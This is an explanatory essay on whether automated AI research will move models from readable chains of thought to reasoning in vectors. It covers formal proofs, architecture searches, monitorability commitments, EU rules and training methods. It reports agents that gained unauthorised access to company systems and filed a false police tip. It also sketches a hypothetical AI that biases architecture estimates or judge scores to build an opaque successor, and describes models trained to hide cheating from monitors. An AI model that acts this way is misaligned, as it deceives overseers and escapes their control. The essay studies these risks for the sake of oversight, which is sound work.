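On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians and programmers still needed only a day to establish that it was correct.

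They did this by running software rather than by reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had already examined that version. Several separate programs, written in different programming languages, then checked the proof.

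People still had to read a small part of the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 175,187 files, two of which contain the whole claim. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that no machine can confirm that the twenty or so lines stating the theorem mean what mathematicians mean by it. If those lines were subtly wrong, the other 17 million lines could be a correct proof of a different statement.

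### Why people still want an explanation

Prose is no longer needed to show that results like these are true, and it may even come second to formal checking. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced three results related to the equations of fluid flow but held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished checking it.

But people kept asking for explanations after the proof was checked. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete explanation that people could follow. On the same day, a version only 76,000 lines long appeared, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read the original and less than three to read the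 short version. Understanding the short version would take much longer, but a person could at least attempt it.

Something similar happened in computer science that October, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used assumption said that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a Lean proof, so nobody needed a second proof to be sure of it, but researchers still posted simpler ones within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A simpler proof makes it easier to see why the hypothesis failed and which of the many results that relied on it can be repaired.

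Claude has also written for people without being required to. In August, an unreleased version showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant points satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Anthropic says the model offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two mathematicians studied the result and wrote an informal note for experts, although there was also a Lean proof.

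In all these cases, people decide what counts as interesting mathematics. If AI systems did all the research, there might be no demand for explanations people can follow, but there would probably still be demand for short proofs, because a compact idea is easier for an AI to reuse as well. A correct proof isn't always reusable. Anthropic says that most of the Fermat proof, for example, is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. AI systems doing research would have their own reasons to tidy up such work, but the tidy version could be in Lean or in vectors instead of English.

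### Designed languages and learned vectors

People designed Lean and Python, and published rules fix what each symbol means, so a move from English to Lean is not a step towards neuralese. A second program can check a Lean proof without any information about the model that wrote it. The vectors in a model's cache have no such rules. Their meaning depends on the model's billions of weights, so even a perfect copy is of little use to someone who doesn't have the model.

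Text in a formal language can still be unreadable in practice because of its length and style, as with 17 million lines of Lean. People or other AI systems can work on this by shortening the text, adding comments and summarising it. They can check a shortened proof with the same tools as the original, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a translation of a vector into words.

Even if every finished product were formal, a monitor would still need the model's reasoning. Python code specifies what a computer will do, but not why the model wrote it, and the model could hide a harmful function among thousands of ordinary ones. A Lean proof that a program meets its specification helps only if the specification rules out the harm.

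Most AI research also has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can confirm that a new model finished training and scored 80% on a benchmark, but not that the benchmark measures a useful ability or that the next training run should use a different architecture. Those judgments depend on arguments, which whoever makes the judgment has to understand. As long as people make the judgments, the arguments have to be in a language people can read.

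## Automated AI research and the choice of architecture

People came up with every alternative to written reasoning described so far, including the looping that OpenAI reportedly built into Astra. The argument that AI researchers would give up text where people would have kept it, or would do so much sooner, has four steps:

1. AI systems can propose, code and test new designs by the thousand, so it becomes cheaper to find one that beats reasoning in text.
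2. They can rewrite the software that a company needs to train and run the new design, so switching becomes cheaper too.
3. Once people stop taking part in the daily work, nobody needs readable reasoning to do their job.
4. AI researchers build more and more on ideas that other AI systems came up with, and English may have no convenient words for them.

Automated AI research would make it easier to find alternatives to text and switch to them. It would also make text less useful to keep, because humans would no longer be reading it and AI systems would develop more of their own vocabulary.

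### When switching pays

A company that weighed all this up would switch if

performance gain > search cost + retraining cost + value of lost readability

The search cost covers finding and testing the new design. The retraining cost covers rebuilding the company's software and training a full-sized model. The last term is what the company would pay to keep the model's reasoning readable to people, for safety, debugging or customer trust.

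The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. In this example, automation cuts labour costs by 90% and leaves computing costs unchanged, and the new design brings a gain of 1,000.

| | People do the research | AI does it | AI does it, readability worth less | AI does it, readability worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, labour | 120 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Search, computing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
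| Retraining, labour | 250 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Retraining, computing | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Lost readability | 500 | 500 | 100 | 800 |
| Total cost | 1,300 | 967 | 567 | 1,267 |
| Decision | Keep text | Switch | Switch | Keep text |

If readability is still worth 500, automation causes a switch only when the gain from the new design is between 967 and 1,300. Below that range no company would switch, and above it even a company run by people would. So automation matters most for designs that are moderately better than text, and most of the published gains from recurrence and looping look moderate.

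Automation could raise or lower the gain from reasoning in vectors instead of text. Automated researchers might find better ways of reasoning in vectors, but they would also improve the text-based models that a new design has to beat. Human researchers have already spent years tuning transformers that reason in text, and thousands of automated researchers could add many more years' worth of tuning in a short time.

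The value of readability is even harder to predict. It could fall because nobody routinely reads the reasoning. It could also rise, because a company whose staff no longer write the code or run the experiments has few other ways to find out what its AI systems are doing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. A company that agreed would value readable reasoning highly. But much of the harm from an AI that nobody can monitor would fall on people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own losses will value readability too little.

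### What automated searches have built

ASI-Arch, a project from Shanghai, is the most detailed public example of AI systems designing AI architectures. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to linear attention, a family of designs that replace a transformer's growing cache with a fixed-size running state. The GatedDeltaNet layers in some Qwen models belong to this family.

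ASI-Arch divides the work among language models with different jobs. A "Researcher" reads summaries of earlier experiments, along with ideas from a database covering about 100 papers, then writes a rationale and code for a new design. An "Engineer" trains a small model with that design and fixes the code if it crashes. An "Analyzer" compares the results with those of similar designs and writes down what seems to have made the difference, for the Researcher to read next time.

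| Stage | Size of model | Training text | Designs tested | Designs that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | 5 |

The project took about 20,000 GPU hours. The best design averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, 0.97 points above the baseline, DeltaNet, which averaged 51.04%. Mamba2, the strongest rival designed by people, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, so the best design's gain was nearly three times as large.

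The improvement is real but small. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, and only 0.29 on six that hadn't. They also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet, so some of the gain came in exchange for slower training.

None of the designs moved away from text. The search changed the layers inside a language model, and every candidate still learned to predict the next token. But this is weak evidence of what automated researchers would choose if they were free to, because Xu and colleagues' rules made a switch almost impossible. An automatic monitor stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as the baseline, which would rule out feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer one token at a time. Another rule rejected any design whose prediction error was more than 10% below the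 baseline, on the assumption that the model was seeing the tokens it was meant to predict, so a real breakthrough could have been rejected too.

ASI-Arch ranked the remaining designs by a simple score:

score = (improvement in prediction + improvement on benchmarks + AI judge's rating) / 3

The score maps each improvement to a range from 0 to 1. The judge, another language model, rated qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty. The formula includes no reward for keeping reasoning readable. In the inequality, this means the search set the value of lost readability at zero. That did no harm here because of the other rules, but a company could easily make the same omission in a search with fewer limits.

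ASI-Arch's designs so far show little sign of a private vocabulary. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the source of each component of each design. It attributed 51.7% of components to the human literature, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and only 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share fell to 6.6%. These designs mostly combined well-tested parts, and an English-speaking engineer can more or less understand their names, such as PathGateFusionNet and ContentSharpRouter.

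However, automated researchers that rely on the literature might still move away from text. The literature now includes Coconut, Huginn and their successors, so a system that searched it for ideas about reasoning would find dozens of ways to reason in vectors, all of which people have tested.

### From small models to commercial ones

Other automated research projects have also kept using text. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best, so it produces ordinary code. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends automated search to training data and training algorithms. It also reports an architecture search on linear attention, with the same numbers as ASI-Arch's search on that topic (1,773 rounds and 105 successful designs), so the two probably describe the same success.

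By October 2026, several groups of AI agents had worked on architecture. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses a team of agents and mentions two other systems, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, that pool designs from agents working separately. Linear attention is a popular subject because small experiments take little compute and there are many options for what the running state stores and how the model updates it. These choices hardly affect whether the model reasons in words.

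*Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gathers evidence from other parts of AI research. In one test, AI agents have to improve small open models by training them further. The best agents scored 25% to 28% by April 2026, while versions trained by the companies' own researchers scored 51%. AI did much better at making a small training program run faster. Claude models made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

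That skill matters for the choice of architecture because slow training is the main obstacle to recurrence. But faster code can't remove the need to process tokens one after another, so progress on this benchmark doesn't show that the obstacle will disappear.

Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas such as the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which came from people. He thinks most progress comes from the more routine work of making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If he is right, AI could carry out a switch to vectors before it could invent such a design itself, because people have already published the basic designs and the remaining work is largely to make them stable, fast and large.

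AI has also begun to contribute ideas at OpenAI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

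This is the closest thing to direct evidence that automation is affecting how much of their reasoning models write down, since better pretraining tends to strengthen unwritten reasoning even when the architecture stays the same. OpenAI has not said what the insights were, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they had this effect.

### How much of the research AI does now

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no one stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix changed during the year. Researchers may have become better at picking suitable tasks.

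Success also varied with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. A new architecture needs a lot of this delivery code. A looped model, for example, stores its cache differently from an ordinary one. AI has therefore not yet made switching architectures as easy as its general programming skill might suggest.

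People also still make the decisions that would lead to a switch. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. The company's staff set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

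But human readers are already becoming scarce relative to the amount of work agents do. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reading about this work would have less than 11 minutes for each hour of it. Researchers also ask each other for less help. Attendance fell at the office hours where OpenAI's teams used to help colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The agents that replaced those conversations still answer in English, but this change shows how quickly daily work can stop depending on people explaining things to each other.

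Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures who does the work, so it could reach 100% while people still chose every architecture.

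METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI assistance speeds up progress at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without that assistance would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

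The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. But even a moderate acceleration matters for the timing of a switch. If research on architecture speeds up as much as everything else, a design that would have taken people two years would take about 13 months at 1.9 times the old pace.

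The acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life". So if a company switched architectures in the next few months, its staff would have made that decision, with AI doing much of the work.

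### Which would come first

| Source | What it expects | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data | Research plausibly close to fully automated | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Clark | At least a 60% chance of an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | End of 2028 |

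*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, includes Todd's extrapolation of a trend in the share of work that Claude leads. But the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first, and OpenAI expects the least automatable work to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its previous goal of an "automated research intern" on time, which gives its next target some credibility. However, an AI researcher that works under human supervision would not fully automate research, and neither would the AI in Clark's forecast if people still had to approve its plans.

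The median Metaculus forecast for the first public neuralese model was June 2027, before any of the dates in the table. The forecast is more than a year old, and a small research model might count. Still, if both this forecast and the automation forecasts are right, people will probably release a neuralese model before AI systems take over the research. Full automation could then lead to wider or deeper use of the design, but it would not be the reason the design first appeared.

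### Large experiments stay expensive

The main reason to doubt that automation would bring a sudden change of architecture is that more researchers are of limited use if they have to share the same computers. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, one of ASI-Arch's exploratory runs took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and one of its final tests took about 1.2 × 10²⁰. With a budget of 10²⁶ operations, a company could repeat the exploratory run about 830 million times or the final test about 850,000 times, but it could train only one model that used the whole budget.

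AI researchers can design any number of architectures, but they have to pay for computing to find out which ones still work at full size. This matters more for recurrence than for many other ideas, because its published gains come from small models. In the invented example above, computing makes up 54% of the search and retraining costs when people do the research and 92% when AI does. Once AI does the research, making labour even cheaper would change the total cost very little.

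AI labour also uses computing power. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use as much as $23,000 worth a day. A fully automated company would have to divide its chips between AI researchers and their experiments.

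Each large experiment also uses computing power that could go to another. In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure computing environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The following week, Astra's share of certain training experiments fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Researchers have to weigh a recurrent design against the other improvements they want to test on the same chips, many of which would be more likely to work.

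However, researchers can do more with the same budget if they choose experiments carefully. About 70% of the designs that ASI-Arch promoted from its smallest models also beat the baseline at 17 times the size, so small-scale tests were a good guide to which designs to try next. Researchers could also avoid repeating pretraining by starting with an existing text-based model and adding recurrence late in training, as *T^2MLR* did. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

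Anthropic expects computing power to eventually limit the pace of AI research, and The Decoder describes a scenario from the company in which AI improves itself without people, as fast as computing power allows. That limit would delay a switch away from natural language without favouring text. It might even make efficient designs more attractive, because a company that had run out of chips would benefit most from a design that reasoned equally well with half the computation.

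### Why AI researchers might keep writing

AI systems doing research would have their own practical reasons to write things down. ASI-Arch depends on written notes. Its Analyzer explains each result in words, its Researcher reads those explanations, and another language model compares the rationale for each new design with earlier ones to avoid repeating an experiment. In the best designs, 44.8% of the components came from lessons from earlier experiments, compared with 38.2% across all designs. The notes seem to have helped, although a language model classified the components and the difference could have other causes.

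Written arguments also make mistakes easier to trace. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Automated AI research would produce similar errors, and an AI that found one would need to know which later experiments relied on it. That could be very hard to work out if all the reasoning were in vectors from several generations of models.

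ASI-Arch can't show that AI systems would choose text, though, because Xu and colleagues built it from commercial models such as o3 and GPT-4.1. These models accept and return text, and outsiders can't make them exchange hidden states. A company that owned its models could replace some of the written notes with shared caches, at least until it changed models.

Even if a model needs to write notes, it may not think in natural language between them. A chemist keeps a notebook that colleagues can follow, but most of the chemist's thinking never goes into it. An AI researcher could reason in vectors for an hour and then write a clear account of its experiment. That account would give future AI researchers the information they needed, but a monitor looking for bad intentions would have only what the first AI chose to write.

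Training on human text has a similarly mixed effect. It strongly inclines AI systems that do research to work in words, and it gives them many human ideas to draw on. But when Xu and colleagues replaced their database of human-selected ideas with one that an AI compiled, their search did about as well over the first 120 results. Both databases drew on research by people. If AI systems come to write most research, later systems will inherit the concepts and notation that earlier ones found useful, and people may have to learn these as they would a foreign language.

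### Readable to whom?

An AI that designs its successor faces some of the same risks that people face now. It may want the successor to keep certain goals, whether these are the company's goals or its own, and will have to check that training has preserved them. Clark illustrates the danger with an alignment method that works 99.9% of the time. If every generation has to get it right, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after *n* generations is

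0.999ⁿ

That is 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that no generation repairs an earlier mistake. Readable reasoning would help most with such repairs, because an AI that could see what had gone wrong in its successor could fix it before training the next one.

This gives even a selfish AI a reason to avoid designs it can't understand. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 can't follow the thoughts of its successor, Agent-4. A real AI in Agent-3's position that cared what its successor wanted might well refuse to build such a system, or insist on having tools for reading its thoughts first.

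But the successor's reasoning only has to be readable to the AI that builds it, so it could be in a dense shorthand, or in vectors that come with a good translator. If the AIs doing the research share the company's aim of keeping people in control, they will value English because people can read it. If they care only about controlling the next generation themselves, they could be very strict about readability and still produce a system whose reasoning no person could follow.

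An AI whose goals conflicted with the company's would have a reason to prefer an architecture whose reasoning people couldn't read. Even without permission to choose the architecture, it could influence the estimates on which people based their choice. For example, it might exaggerate the gain from a recurrent design or run only a weak test of the readable alternative. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some of its training for two weeks. By September, its staff could not assume that their research agents would stay within bounds. The incident shows that systems doing research can interfere with the conditions under which they work, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted to hide their reasoning.

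Under ASI-Arch's scoring formula, a small influence from the AI judge could decide which design wins. Suppose one design scores 0.70 for prediction, 0.70 for benchmarks and 0.50 from the judge, for a total of 0.63. A less readable design scores 0.65 on both measurements, but the judge gives it 0.70 for elegance and novelty, so it wins with 0.67. Xu and colleagues found that the judge's influence grew late in the search, because further measured improvements added less and less to the score. Nothing suggests that their judge had a hidden preference, but such a preference would leave little evidence beyond slightly generous scores for certain designs.

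An honest AI could produce the same outcome if people forgot to include readability in the score. This seems the more likely way for automation to cause a switch, since it requires no deception and both ASI-Arch's formula and ordinary benchmarks already leave readability out. It is also easier to prevent, because a company could automatically reject any design with too much serial depth between tokens, as ASI-Arch did with runs that were too slow. An AI trying to create an opaque successor would then have to evade an explicit rule, which is easier to detect than a biased rating.

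## Commitments, rules and tools that favour readable reasoning

A company could forbid its automated researchers to build any system that reasons at length without writing the reasoning down. It would need a reason to set that limit, and a reason to keep it if a competitor without one pulled ahead.

### What researchers asked for in 2025

The nearest thing to a common position across the industry is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors include Pachocki and other staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed it. The authors ask developers to:

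1. develop standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning;
2. publish the results in system cards, along with the methods and their limitations;
3. take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Only the request about decisions could keep a company using text. For example, if training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, the company might go back to an earlier saved copy. It might also weigh whether to use an architecture without monitorable reasoning, and explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model.

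The paper's recommendations are not binding, and a company could follow all of them and still release a model that reasons in vectors. The paper presents its authors' views, not necessarily those of their employers, and expects companies to make trade-offs. It also warns that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form could hinder better safety methods.

OpenAI has done much of the measuring and reporting. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the company's test datasets and the code for scoring them. Outsiders learned of the decline from OpenAI's system card for Astra, which has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitorability. The company has been less open about its decisions. It has not confirmed that Astra is looped or explained how it weighed that choice. OpenAI could reply that the paper's example concerns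 architectures without monitorable reasoning, and that monitors can still use much of what Astra writes.

### What readable reasoning is worth to a company

Developers already use chains of thought to find faults. Korbak and colleagues mention bugs in the software around an agent, test answers that a model had memorized rather than worked out, and agents that wrote in their reasoning that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. A company that sells agents with access to bank accounts would pay a lot to catch such transfers.

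Readable reasoning also helps a company justify its releases. Wang and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases". Safety cases are OpenAI's arguments that its systems are safe enough to train and use. Without monitorability, OpenAI would need another basis for those arguments.

Customers benefit less directly. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the text from pressure to look good, and a secondary one was to stop competitors from training models on it. But customers who never see the reasoning can't choose a company because its models reason more clearly, and they might not notice if a model began reasoning in vectors instead of text. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing customers the reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but their complaints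 might push the company to train the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

OpenAI's December 2025 study of monitorability found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The study compared a family of models trained across a hundredfold range of pretraining computation, all given reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. Choosing the smaller model means using more computation per answer and accepting slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The study trained each model only once and left out the time users would spend waiting, so the real tax could be higher.

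Asking questions afterwards takes fewer resources, because a company can limit it to cases where something looks wrong. In the same study, researchers asked models whether they had done anything "sketchy". Reading the reasoning behind the reply helped the monitor more than reading the reply alone, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A company would lose that source of evidence if the reasoning moved into vectors.

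### What the EU's code requires

Two days after OpenAI published the system card, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under European rules, the reporting requested in the 2025 paper becomes a filing with a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) largely supports this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a Model Report on each of their most advanced models by the time they put it on the market. The report must cover material changes in the risks from such models. The code's examples include new architectures that materially improve efficiency or ability, and information about whether "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

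Astra's text is still legible but contains less of the reasoning. The code would probably cover that change too, because it mentions legibility only as an example of information about how well safeguards work. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send this part without delay.

The report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop other models, and which techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including the use of other AI systems. The company must keep a detailed description of the architecture and show it to the AI Office on request, so the AI Office can find out whether Astra is looped even if the public can't.

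The code doesn't ban any architecture. A company may go ahead only if it judges the model's large-scale risks acceptable, but the company writes its own criteria for that judgment.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying law, the EU's AI Act, is binding. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. As of April 2026, the list did not include Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't follow the code must show by other means that they comply with the law, and report their measures to the AI Office.

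Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. She objects that companies still partly define what "safe" means and don't have to disclose the choices behind their definitions. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for its work. The office could therefore receive a report about a new architecture without realising its importance.

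The code's biggest gap for automated research is that a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. The code calls for risk assessment throughout development, but a company that used a neuralese model only for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, would not yet have to file a report.

### The argument from accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. They start from incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at the AI platform Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

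After an incident like the false tip, investigators need to know whether the agent misunderstood its task, believed it was in a simulation or meant to deceive. The message to the police could be the same in each case, but the right response would be very different. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also counts understanding an incident after the fact as part of oversight. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but it is much better evidence than vectors that nobody can read.

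Legal liability could also discourage companies from keeping readable reasoning. Text that reveals an agent's intentions might reveal that its developer overlooked a warning, so a company afraid of lawsuits might prefer not to have such text. Accountability therefore gives companies a reason to keep readable records only if the law penalises them for not having any.

### Limits on the pace of research

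Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until these exist. He also expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress. If a safety bar required proof that monitoring worked, even a company that cared only about speed would have a reason to keep reasoning readable, because unreadable reasoning could halt its development.

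OpenAI has suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity, and show adequate safeguards before building models that go past them. This would slow one cause of unwritten reasoning, but Kaplan, of Anthropic, objects that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That seems likely, because a company that couldn't improve its base model would look for progress elsewhere. Models might then write out more of their reasoning but also gain more control over what they write, which could make the written reasoning less trustworthy.

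Moving computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning could also favour recurrent architectures, because recurrence slows reinforcement learning far less than pretraining.

| What the rule limits | Effect on unwritten reasoning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Slows gains from better prediction | Loops, recurrence and more reinforcement learning |
| Serial depth between tokens | Prevents long chains of vectors | Doing more in each forward pass |
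| Failures by monitors in standard tests | Discourages any change that makes misbehaviour harder to catch | Misbehaviour that the tests don't resemble |
| Overall pace of development | Delays every kind of gain | Which designs companies choose |

A limit on monitoring failures comes closest to what people want, because it applies whether the failures come from a new architecture, better pretraining or a habit of leaving things out. But it also depends most on the quality of the tests, and companies would have a strong incentive to make the tests easy.

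### Training that rewards informative reasoning

Companies could also train models to put more of their reasoning into text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first work out how much a chain of thought can help an ideal monitor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2*I*)

The gain is relative to a monitor that sees only the prompt. *I* is the amount of information, in nats, that the reasoning adds about what the monitor is meant to detect, such as whether the answer is a cheat. If *I* is 0.02, reading the reasoning can improve the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

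Rewarding *I* directly would require knowing which answers are cheats. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning for being informative about the answer, whatever the answer is. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and each attempt gets the score

ln( probability of the answer after its own reasoning / average probability of the same answer after each of the 16 chains of thought )

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after any of the 16 pieces of reasoning, the score is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. The reward adjusts for the answer's length and has an upper limit.

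The team tried this on three tasks with loopholes, using models with about 7 billion parameters. In the coding task, a model could write code that passed only the two tests it could see. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, and the checker accepted anything that compiled, including trivial statements.

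When rewarded only for the task, the maths and Lean models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then submit a cheat. An extra reward for satisfying a monitor made models hide their cheating more. The coding model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. When the researchers added the information reward as well, the coding model stopped cheating and the maths model never started. The Lean model still cheated, but much less.

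Another language model rated how fully the reasoning explained the answer, from 0 to 4:

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility stayed above 3.9 out of 4 even when the models hid their cheating. The ratings in the table can also mislead. In maths, the monitor reward raised the rating from 2.13 to 3.27 while the monitor got worse at spotting cheating, so an explanation can look complete without being honest.

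A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, partly exploited the information reward when the researchers hinted at how it worked. With one hint, 55% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% without it. A judge model flagged deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and the researchers argue that repetition alone raises the reward little, because the same answer is often predictable from the other attempts too. It is unclear how much the information reward reduces accuracy. With an ordinary prompt, the model scored 81.6% with the information reward and 91.4% with the task reward, but the gap almost disappeared when the prompt included a hint.

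A more serious weakness is that the score depends on how well the model itself can predict the answer from its reasoning, so a private code that only the model understood would score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues rarely saw such codes but accept that they are possible, so a company would still have to check that people could read the text. It would also have to train on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid.

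Other proposals aim to reduce a model's opportunity to think silently. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a model that learns to stop its forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict, so that it can't use the remaining layers for reasoning it never writes down. This is almost the reverse of looping. Stopping early could also save computation, which would give companies a commercial reason to try it.

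### Translating hidden states into text

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, but that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Pachocki also hopes to combine chain-of-thought reading with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. Companies need such tools even if they never adopt neuralese, because ordinary transformers are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

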